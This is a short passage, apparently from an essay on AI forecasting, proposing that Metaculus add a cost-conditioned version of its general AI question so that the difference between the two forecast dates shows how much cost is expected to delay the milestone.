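Metaculus could isolate the effect of cost by opening a second version of its general AI question that also requires the system to complete each test for less than a person would charge. This condition would be much easier to settle than the HLMI cost clause, because people already charge known prices for two hours of conversation, an exam, a set of programming problems and the assembly of a model car. If the same forecasters answered both versions, the gap between their dates would be a direct estimate of how long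 they expect cost to delay the milestone.
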